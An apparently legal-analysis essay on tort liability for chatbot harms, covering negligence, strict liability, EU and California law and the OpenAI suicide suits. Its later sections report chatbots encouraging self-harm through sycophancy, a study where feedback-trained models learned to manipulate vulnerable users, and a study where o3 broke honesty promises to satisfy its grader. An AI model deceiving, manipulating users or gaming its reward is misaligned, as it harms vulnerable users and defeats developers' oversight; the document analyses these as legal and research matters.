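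Negligence also has the practical advantage of covering conduct that has little to do with a product's design. The woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that the company was careless in designing GPT-4o. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, she also alleges that it carelessly gave or restored access to users it should have known were dangerous.

### When a company owes a duty of care

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A defendant who wants an exception has to persuade a judge to create one. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the factors judges should consider when deciding whether to do so.

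Three of the Rowland factors concern foreseeability: whether the harm was foreseeable, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to that injury. The other four, which concern policy, are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community, and the availability and cost of insurance. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) explains that a judge weighs the factors for a whole category of cases. The jury then considers what the particular defendant did.

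Most of the factors seem to favor a duty of care from chatbot companies to their own users. Researchers had written about sycophancy before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be suicidal. When a user has died, the injury is certain, though the survivors who allege delusional disorders may have more to prove.

Moral blame requires more than ordinary carelessness. Groban gives examples from earlier cases, such as knowing about a hidden danger and failing to act, profiting from a risk one created, or having more control over the risk than the injured person. Chatbot companies have much more control than their users do. The factor that most helps OpenAI is probably the effect on the community, since a judge might worry that a duty would push companies to refuse to answer frank questions about suicide or medication.

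Conduct and injury are more closely connected here than in some suits against social media companies. A California appeals court has refused to revive four school districts' negligence claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts were a step removed from the children using the apps, whereas Adam Raine was using ChatGPT himself.

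Character Technologies argued that Garcia had not alleged any legal duty (quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026), but Judge Conway disagreed. Quinn Emanuel attributes Conway's ruling to the foreseeable risks of humanlike chatbots, though she was applying Florida law and Schulman will have to apply California's factors.

### Negligence without a defect

Gilead Sciences sold an HIV drug called TDF while developing a related drug, TAF. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Gilead say it knew TAF was easier on the kidneys and bones. Gilead stopped work on TAF in 2004, after a two-week trial with 30 people, and didn't get it approved until 2015. The plaintiffs alleged that the company delayed TAF to make the most of its patents. They conceded that TDF wasn't defective and sued for negligence over the delay.

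On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled for Gilead. Groban, writing for the majority, held that a drug maker owes no duty of care to users of a nondefective drug when deciding whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one. The majority seriously doubted that anyone can sue a manufacturer for negligence over a product without proving a defect, but left that question open. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero agreed only with the result and would have required proof of a defect. Justice Kelli Evans dissented, accusing the majority of giving drug companies "sweeping immunity".

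The *Gilead* decision makes negligence a less reliable fallback for the families suing OpenAI. If ChatGPT is a product and a jury finds no defect in it, OpenAI can argue that the negligence claims fail as well. But the defect requirement comes from product law. If OpenAI persuades Schulman that ChatGPT is a service, it will have trouble relying on *Gilead*, and the families could sue under the general duty in section 1714 without proving a defect. OpenAI may therefore have to choose between arguing that ChatGPT is a service and arguing that the negligence claims require a defect.

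*Gilead* most threatens the claim that OpenAI should have replaced GPT-4o sooner with a safer model, but even there the comparison is loose. Groban stressed that nobody could know in 2004 how later trials, regulators and doctors would treat TAF. OpenAI needs no regulator's approval to change its chatbot, and in April 2025 it began restoring an older version of GPT-4o within days of replacing it.

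His concern about testing is more relevant to AI. Companies might avoid early tests of a safer alternative if the results could become evidence of negligence. He still kept ordinary claims of negligent design, because a jury can use the evidence available at the time of sale to judge a product that reached the market.

### Learned Hand's formula

Once a judge finds a duty, the jury decides whether the company breached it. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), which Guerrero quotes in her concurrence, the California Supreme Court described reasonable care in design as a balance of the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of a precaution that would avoid it.

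Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, had already expressed this idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Under the formula, a defendant who omits a precaution is careless if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the resulting loss (L).

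Suppose a company is considering a safeguard that stops a conversation about self-harm and connects the user to a crisis counselor. The numbers here are invented. A million people at real risk talk to the chatbot each year, and the safeguard would prevent ten deaths a year, or one for every 100,000 of them. If we value each death at $10 million, P times L is $100 per person at risk, or $100 million a year. The counselors and engineers would cost $40 million, so the company would be careless to leave the safeguard out.

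Now suppose the filter is crude and also interrupts eight million helpful conversations a year with nurses asking about overdoses, novelists, and people grieving for someone who died by suicide. If each interruption deprives the user of help worth $10, the burden rises by $80 million to $120 million, and leaving out the filter is no longer careless.

The company isn't finished, however. Spending another $15 million might improve the filter enough to reduce the wrongly interrupted conversations to one million.

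| Invented yearly figures | No false alarms | Crude filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and engineering | $40 million | $40 million | $55 million |
| Help lost by other users | $0 | $80 million | $10 million |
| Total burden (B) | $40 million | $120 million | $65 million |
| Expected loss avoided (P × L) | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Careless to leave it out? | Yes | No | Yes |

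A safeguard can also cost more than the losses it prevents even if it doesn't inconvenience novelists. If being cut off at 3 a.m. led to seven deaths among the people at risk, the safeguard would save only three lives on balance, avoiding $30 million in losses at a cost of $40 million.

A jury is unlikely to settle on figures like these, and any dollar value for a comforting conversation is mostly guesswork. But the formula shows which facts matter. For example, the Raines' lawyers will want to know how often OpenAI's self-harm filter was wrong as well as how often it was right.

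The precaution can also be a test. In the version of Martin's story where the company never noticed the problem, a tester could have spent an afternoon telling the model that he was quitting lithium. That is almost no burden compared with the risk of a manic episode, so skipping the test looks careless. In the gardening version, nobody had reason to suspect the danger, and P, the probability of harm as judged beforehand, was close to zero.

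This is much like the risk-utility test, except that the jury judges the company's conduct and, in California, the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff instead of shifting to the company.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

One court has already ruled on whether OpenAI was careless about ChatGPT's output, though in a defamation case. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

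Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when there is no factual dispute for a jury to decide.

Cason gave three independent reasons, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her at length on each. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, so a reader in his position wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

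Walters argued that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without facing liability for the model's mistakes, however careful the developer had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to avoid errors and warn users "industry-leading", and Walters didn't try to rebut that.

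A Georgia trial court's ruling doesn't bind California judges, but Cason's point about knowledge should also apply to physical harm. A company can know that its model sometimes fails without having been careless, so the plaintiff needs to name something the company should have done. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that a friend-of-the-court brief made the same point, urging Cason to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the output.

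The families suing OpenAI have done more than Walters did. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, reports that Zane Shamblin's parents name several safer alternatives, including ending conversations about self-harm, escalating crises, and using guardrails that OpenAI already applied elsewhere. The families will still need evidence that these alternatives were feasible and would have helped, and OpenAI will have its own experts.

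The warnings are a weaker defense in other cases. They defeated Walters's claim because defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, and Riehl didn't believe what ChatGPT said about him. Adam Raine's parents complain mainly about encouragement and instructions, which can hurt someone whether or not they are accurate. The suits over medical advice are closer to *Walters*, but the Florida pastor says he did rely on what ChatGPT told him.

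AEI, a Washington think tank, sees the outcome as an incentive for AI companies to be open about their products' problems. That seems right as long as courts also look at what a company did to fix those problems, as Cason did. If a disclaimer were enough by itself, a company could publish one and spend nothing on fixes.

### Negligence per se and words nobody chose

A plaintiff can sometimes rely on a statute instead of arguing about what careful developers do. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and the violation caused an injury. The law must have been meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect a group that includes the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

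Several of the families rely on California's ban on aiding suicide, section 401 of the Penal Code. Their petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites it along with the involuntary manslaughter statute. The ban is meant to prevent suicide and protect suicidal people, but it applies only to someone who "deliberately" aids, advises or encourages a suicide.

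If a person had typed the replies Adam allegedly received, a jury could ask what that person meant, but nobody at OpenAI typed them. Courts usually determine a company's state of mind from that of its people, and the law has no settled way of treating a model's output as deliberate. OpenAI's staff deliberately trained and released GPT-4o, but that is very different from deliberately encouraging Adam to die. In *McCollum*, the family of the young Ozzy Osbourne listener also invoked section 401, and the appeals court required active, intentional participation in the suicide.

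Walters faced a similar problem. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), that meant showing OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that it was likely circulating false information. Presumably nobody at the company had seen the accusation before Riehl did.

The families could ask courts to look at the earlier decision to release the model. Suppose managers read in a memo that their model encourages suicidal users to kill themselves, then released it anyway. They would have known that it was likely to harm someone, though not whom. That sounds reckless, but a judge might still hesitate to call it deliberate encouragement.

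The manslaughter theory that Shamblin's parents use may fit better. Involuntary manslaughter can rest on criminal negligence, which is conduct so careless that it shows disregard for human life, so nobody needs to have chosen the chatbot's words. A jury could consider whether releasing the model was that careless, though it would be unusual to call the release of a popular chatbot manslaughter.

Other statutes don't depend on intent in the same way. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiff combines negligence per se with new state laws on professional licensing and AI disclosure. A court can check whether a company made a required disclosure without considering the company's intent.

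Licensing laws have a different weakness, because a missing license doesn't prove the advice was bad. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a woman allegedly paralyzed by an unlicensed chiropractor still had to prove that he lacked skill or care. The state later changed that rule by statute.

### Who sets the standard, and who can see the tests

Juries have much less guidance on what a careful chatbot developer would do than on what a careful surgeon would do. Surgeons have textbooks and licensing boards, and other surgeons can testify about what a careful one would have done. Goldman worries that OpenAI will nearly always meet the industry standard because, as the biggest company, it essentially sets that standard, while smaller companies may struggle to keep up.

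But courts don't have to accept industry practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied such radios, but he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt new safety equipment. If OpenAI and all its competitors failed to test long conversations about suicide, a jury could find all of them careless.

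Legislatures can also set part of the standard of care. California's Companion Chatbot Law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services. An operator without one would have difficulty arguing that it had been careful.

Hidden evidence is a more serious problem for the negligence view. Plaintiffs can get test results through discovery, but outsiders may never see them, especially if the case settles. In *Walters*, part of the record was sealed from November 2024 until April 2025. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) shows that a New York University law clinic had to ask the court to open it, and that neither side objected.

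Discovery is also expensive. The families in the California cases expect to go through terabytes of data and question many witnesses, including experts. Plaintiffs in thirty-three suits can share that cost, but Martin, suing alone over two broken legs, might not find a lawyer willing to pay it.

When plaintiffs can't tell what went wrong, courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. This doctrine, called *res ipsa loquitur*, covers accidents that ordinarily don't happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Bad chatbot replies don't fit it easily because they happen even when developers are careful. This makes a negligence rule seem fair to companies, but it also makes negligence harder for injured people to prove.

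Quinn Emanuel advises companies that their recordkeeping choices may later affect their liability. Thorough testing creates memos that a jury may read, so a company that tests little leaves the plaintiff less to find. A jury can treat the failure to test as careless in itself. But Martin would still have to prove that the missing test would have revealed the problem, and that the company could then have fixed it before he wrote about his pills.

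## The view that liability should not depend on fault

In the unforeseeable version of Martin's story, the company took every sensible precaution. It couldn't have known that training its chatbot on gardening questions would make the chatbot encourage him to stop taking lithium. Under a negligence rule, Martin bears the cost of his broken legs. Supporters of no-fault liability think the company should bear it instead.

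One argument for this view is that the company profits from taking the risk. Suppose again that one conversation in ten million goes wrong, out of a billion a day, and that each of those hundred conversations does $100,000 of harm on average. The total is $10 million a day, or one cent per conversation, which the company could add to its prices or pay to an insurer. If liability depended on fault, Martin would lose months of wages while everyone else saved a cent per conversation.

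The company also knows the most about the risk and can do the most about it. Gabison and Xian connect this argument to a law and economics theory that places liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Users may be unable to tell whether an AI system has a defect, and they usually couldn't fix one if they found it.

Under a no-fault rule, Martin would also not have to search for a memo. Strict product liability already partly relieves him of that burden, but he would still have to prove a defect.

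### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay for the foreseeable harm that results from the inherent danger, even if they were careful.

Weil argues that courts ask too little in negligence cases. When a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether she was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a jury might ask whether OpenAI ran the usual tests, but probably not whether anyone should have released a system that nobody fully understood. If the industry's best practices aren't good enough, a company can follow all of them and still do a lot of damage without having to pay for it.

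He called negligence the only clearly available route to liability, but he wrote this before Judge Conway's ruling in Garcia's case. She let product claims proceed, which slightly narrows the gap he describes.

The more unusual part of Weil's proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concerns punitive damages. Some AI disasters could be so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards wouldn't do much to prevent them. Weil therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, the company should pay for the injury and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

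His example is an AI system that struggles to recruit patients for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this, and a court can award the patients damages. But a more capable system with the same flaw might have hidden it until it could do much worse harm.

Extra damages for near misses can cover the loss from a catastrophe only if near misses are common enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, courts can cover the whole loss by adding $1 billion to the damages for each one. If there are only ten, courts would have to add $100 billion each time, which is more than the company and its insurers could pay.

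Most of the chatbot suits don't fit this part of Weil's proposal well. A suicide is a terrible loss, but courts know how to award damages for it, and it doesn't obviously reveal a risk to millions of people. The Gavalas case fits better. If the complaint is right that Gemini sent a user to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, a jury could see a near miss, though it would still have to estimate how much more harm could have resulted. For Martin or the Raines, the useful part of the proposal is strict liability.

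By February 2026, Weil's proposals also included compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), which advertised a talk by him. He admits in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his recommendations are much more controversial than his account of current law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, for example, think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability makes developers face the cost of the risks they create.

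### Dynamite, dogs and employees

Judges already impose liability without fault in a few situations, and a plaintiff's lawyer could argue that a chatbot belongs with them.

Blasting is the obvious comparison for a danger that remains after every precaution. But the doctrine covers only activities that aren't in common use, and very many people talk to chatbots. Weil could say that the relevant activity is building frontier models, which only a few companies do. However, only a few companies transmit electricity, and the third Restatement still regards that as common because electricity reaches nearly every home.

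The doctrine protects people like the neighbor hit by the rubble, but it generally excludes those who approached the danger to get some benefit from it. Adam Raine, for example, went to ChatGPT for help with schoolwork. So even if a court accepted the comparison, the doctrine might help Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, who was killed by a user, but not the users themselves.

Animals are a better match for emergent behavior because their owners don't plan for them to bite. The law holds a tiger's owner strictly liable, but a chatbot that helps nearly everyone is more like a dog. Under the traditional rule, which California and many other states have replaced for dog bites, the owner is strictly liable only if he knew that this dog was unusually dangerous. That rule would make the company liable in the version of Martin's story with the memo, but not in the gardening version. It would also leave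 unclear how to treat updates. If GPT-4o is known to flatter people and OpenAI replaces it with a new model, a court could treat the replacement as a new dog or as the same dog after some training.

Employers have to pay for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they hired and supervised them carefully. This is the only one of the three comparisons that involves conversation. If a pharmacy's nurse had told Martin to trust his own mind and stop taking lithium, the pharmacy would probably have to pay.

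But the employee must have done something wrong, so a court would need to decide which human job the chatbot was doing. Its reply was careless by the standard for nurses, but just bad advice by the standard for friends, who owe very little. Gabison and Xian point out that current AI agents can't enter a real agency relationship because they can't consent to one. In their examples, the "employer" is often the user, such as a traveler who has an AI book his trip. Treating the user as the employer works when the AI harms a hotel, but when it harms the traveler, he would be both plaintiff and defendant.

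None of these analogies shows how badly a conversation must go before someone has to pay. Suppose the chatbot had told Martin, accurately and with suitable cautions, that lithium can damage the kidneys, and he had stopped taking it for that reason. A rule based only on causation would make the company pay for any resulting harm too. Legislators have mostly avoided this result by still requiring a defect, or by making companies liable for breaking specific rules.

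### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that may not have covered software. The new directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. No court has applied it yet. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so replacing the model behind an existing chatbot might bring the chatbot under the 2024 directive.

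Under the directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore help it much less in Paris than in San Francisco. But the European Parliament and Council write in the preamble that "information is not" a product, and give media files and e-books as examples. A company could argue that a chatbot's reply is information too.

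A chatbot company arguing against liability without fault would have some support from a 2021 case in the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper. A health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. But the advice had nothing to do with the paper it was printed on, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to compose replies. I expect the newspaper case to matter most when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, and much less when a family complains about months of flattery.

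The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The survivors who allege delusional disorders would qualify if a doctor confirmed the diagnosis, but a user who was only upset would not. The directive might also cover debt that someone ran up during a delusion, as a loss resulting from the illness, but it would not cover debt alone.

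Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, including by children, and any ability to keep learning after release. A company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

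That sentence does not fully settle the matter of emergent behavior, because a preamble guides judges without creating a rule of its own. The binding article only lists continued learning as one factor to consider. Most of a chatbot's behavior also comes from training before release, although memory changes how it responds to a user from month to month.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If Martin lived in Lyon and could show that his claim was plausible, the court could order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. It would also presume a defect if the chatbot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

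Another presumption could matter more for chatbots. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity and say that claimants need not explain how an AI system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

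### Could a company say that nobody could have known?

The directive lets a company escape liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This defense at first seems well suited to emergent behavior.

The defense is narrower than that, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the company itself knew. The defense fails in the version of Martin's story where nobody tried the obvious experiment, since a simple test would have revealed the problem. It also fails for the company with the memo. OpenAI's explanation that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy would also be a poor basis for the defense, because the gap was in the company's testing, not in human knowledge.

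A defect can also be discoverable without being predictable. It may be impossible to predict from a model's training how it will respond to a man who is quitting lithium, but anyone can send it such a message and read the reply. The defense is stronger for behavior that appears only after months of conversation, or once in ten million times. Even then, a claimant could argue that the company should have run millions of simulated conversations.

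Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the old directive in 1995, after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. Bottlers knew that reused glass could have fine cracks, although no inspection could find all of them. The court rejected the defense because the danger was known. By that reasoning, a company that knows its models sometimes flatter vulnerable people can't use the defense on the grounds that it couldn't tell which conversation would go wrong.

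That leaves the gardening version, where the defense might succeed, at least at first. But the directive also covers the period when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a company controls its chatbot for as long as it can update it. Once researchers published the link between gardening and lithium, the company would have trouble using the defense for later injuries. A national government can also remove the defense for particular kinds of product if it can justify doing so in the public interest.

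A company would often do better to argue that its chatbot wasn't defective, because the public isn't entitled to expect a perfect one.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before harm occurs, but it may leave liability law to deal with much of the harm chatbots cause. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over long conversations, and that telling users they are talking to an AI doesn't stop them from becoming attached to it.

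### What California has changed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with autonomy more directly. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). The bill's author, Maggy Krell, had chatbots in mind and referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

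AB 316's main effect is probably to stop a company from presenting its model as an independent wrongdoer. OpenAI, for example, can't tell a California jury that GPT-4o acted on its own. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so OpenAI can argue that nobody could have foreseen what GPT-4o would do. The plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

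The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Companion Chatbot Law, gives anyone injured by a violation a new claim for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Injured people also keep their other claims. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes ChatGPT, but excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service.

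Someone suing under SB 243 doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, but does have to prove a violation. A company that has the required protocol for suicidal users doesn't clearly break the law if the protocol fails once. The law is therefore better suited to cases where a company did nothing than to cases where it tried to prevent harm but its model behaved in ways it didn't expect.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law, named after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. According to the official summary published by CalMatters (2026), from July 2027 companies must also assess the risks to children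 before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

An earlier draft would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. This requirement would have come closest to judging companies by what their chatbots do, regardless of the procedures the companies followed. The draft would also have allowed punitive damages. Neither provision appears in the summary of the final law.

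New York also has a companion chatbot law, S-3008C. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as the first such law with protections designed for minors, and notes that that law's private right to sue has drawn attention because of the potential damages.

### The AI LEAD Act and federal preemption

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a national product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

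The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would classify AI systems as products and include "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the definition of a product's design. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The bill therefore clearly addresses emergent behavior, though a claimant would still have to show a defect.

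The bill generally requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. But its text attaches that requirement to the claim for carelessness, so a plaintiff could argue that it doesn't apply to the strict liability claim. If the senators didn't intend this, they would have to redraft the section. National Law Review points out that the bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law, and that companies might challenge this as unfair.

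Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. The AI LEAD Act would do so only where the two conflict, and it would let states keep stronger protections. Other federal proposals would override state law more broadly. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them, but not child-safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and California passed Adam's Law nine months later.

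### What no-fault liability could cost

The argument that companies can insure the risk depends on insurers being able to estimate it. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer can predict next year's total fairly well, but a bad update to a chatbot reaches everyone who uses it at once. Gabison and Xian note that AI providers may resist liability because they can't anticipate how people will use their systems and so can't estimate the risk.

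A legal limit on damages would make the risk easier to insure. Congress set one for nuclear power in 1957, but Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, since a cap removes part of the reason to prevent the largest disasters. The EU directive forbids national caps. Weil concedes that insurers and courts would need better ways to measure what a model might do, and that the figure of a cent per conversation is a guess until they have them.

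Small companies might find the cost harder to bear. When California was considering Adam's Law, American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also lets a small software maker agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek repayment after compensating a victim, who can still sue either of them. Such agreements seem a sensible way to protect small firms, because exempting the firms from liability would leave someone in Martin's position worse off merely for picking a startup's chatbot.

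The strongest objection is that users might lose services that help them. Weil answers that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and keep the product available. This works when a product's price reflects what it is worth to people, but it works less well for a free chatbot that talks someone out of suicide, since the company earns almost nothing from doing so.

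Suppose that a chatbot's frank conversations about suicide prevent ten deaths a year and contribute to two. A company liable for every death its chatbot contributed to would pay for the two and get no credit for the ten. Under the risk-utility test, a jury could weigh the ten deaths prevented against the two.

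## Can behavior learned in training count as a design?

The families suing OpenAI say it designed ChatGPT's harmful behavior. OpenAI could answer that a design is a plan, and that nobody planned the sentences the families complain about.

An AI company picks the text it trains on, decides what to reward, and chooses which finished model to release and sell. Similarly, a drug company doesn't plan its drug's side effects, but it chooses the molecule that causes them. If a design covered only what the designers had worked out in detail, a company could escape liability more easily the less it understood its own product.

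But retraining a language model to remove flattery may also change how it answers questions about chemistry, whereas an engineer can usually change one part of a ladder and leave the rest alone. The model's replies also vary, even to the same question. If a jury can call any behavior learned in training a design, it might find a defect whenever someone gets hurt.

The families can reply that they are suing over a tendency, which may stay the same while the chatbot's wording varies. Gabison and Xian note that courts sometimes treat a design claim much like a negligence claim, by asking what alternatives existed. Whether a trained tendency should count as a design then depends mostly on whether the company's choices made it more likely, whether the company could have known about it, and whether the company could have released something safer. If all three are true, "nobody planned it" is a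 weak defense. If no choice made any difference, or nobody could have found the problem, calling the tendency a design would only be a way to make the company pay.

### Did a choice make the behavior more likely?

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented example. OpenAI often tests training changes separately before combining them into one model, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial when tested alone. They were meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI blames the combination for the sycophancy, and thinks the reward for thumbs-up clicks probably made it worse, since users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

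People at OpenAI chose each of these changes but not their combined effect. That is a fairly ordinary design problem, like that of a doctor who has to check how two individually safe drugs interact.

Several things changed at once in April, so we can't tell from that episode how much the new reward contributed. An experiment can isolate one change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained for safety and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

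The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Nobody had told it to target anyone. If a real company trained a model on feedback like this, its average user might see nothing wrong.

These ratings came from simulated users the researchers had set up to reward bad advice. The model was also trained mainly on user feedback, whereas OpenAI combined user feedback with many other signals. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce targeted encouragement, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's behavior came from such training.

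A decision about tone can also make a chatbot less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked them questions with checkable answers. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

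Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on a cold, concise version of the same conversations, which did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. So the warmth seems to have caused the errors. This is a problem for a company that says it wanted its chatbot to sound kind but never wanted it to agree with falsehoods. However, the questions came from trivia, medical exams and similar sources, and agreeing that London is the capital of France is very different from agreeing that someone's mother is a spy.

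Training can also teach a model something more general than agreeing with people. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied o3, an OpenAI model trained heavily by reinforcement learning. It tested whether o3 had learned to do what its developers intended or to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. These usually look the same, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

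The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, separated the two by training copies of the model on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Between the two versions, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader, though nobody had set out to train this.

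OpenAI never released these versions, which had no safety training, and the tests involved no distressed users. The tests are still good evidence against treating everything a model does as a series of accidents, because a habit like this affects its behavior on many different tasks.

### Could the company have known?

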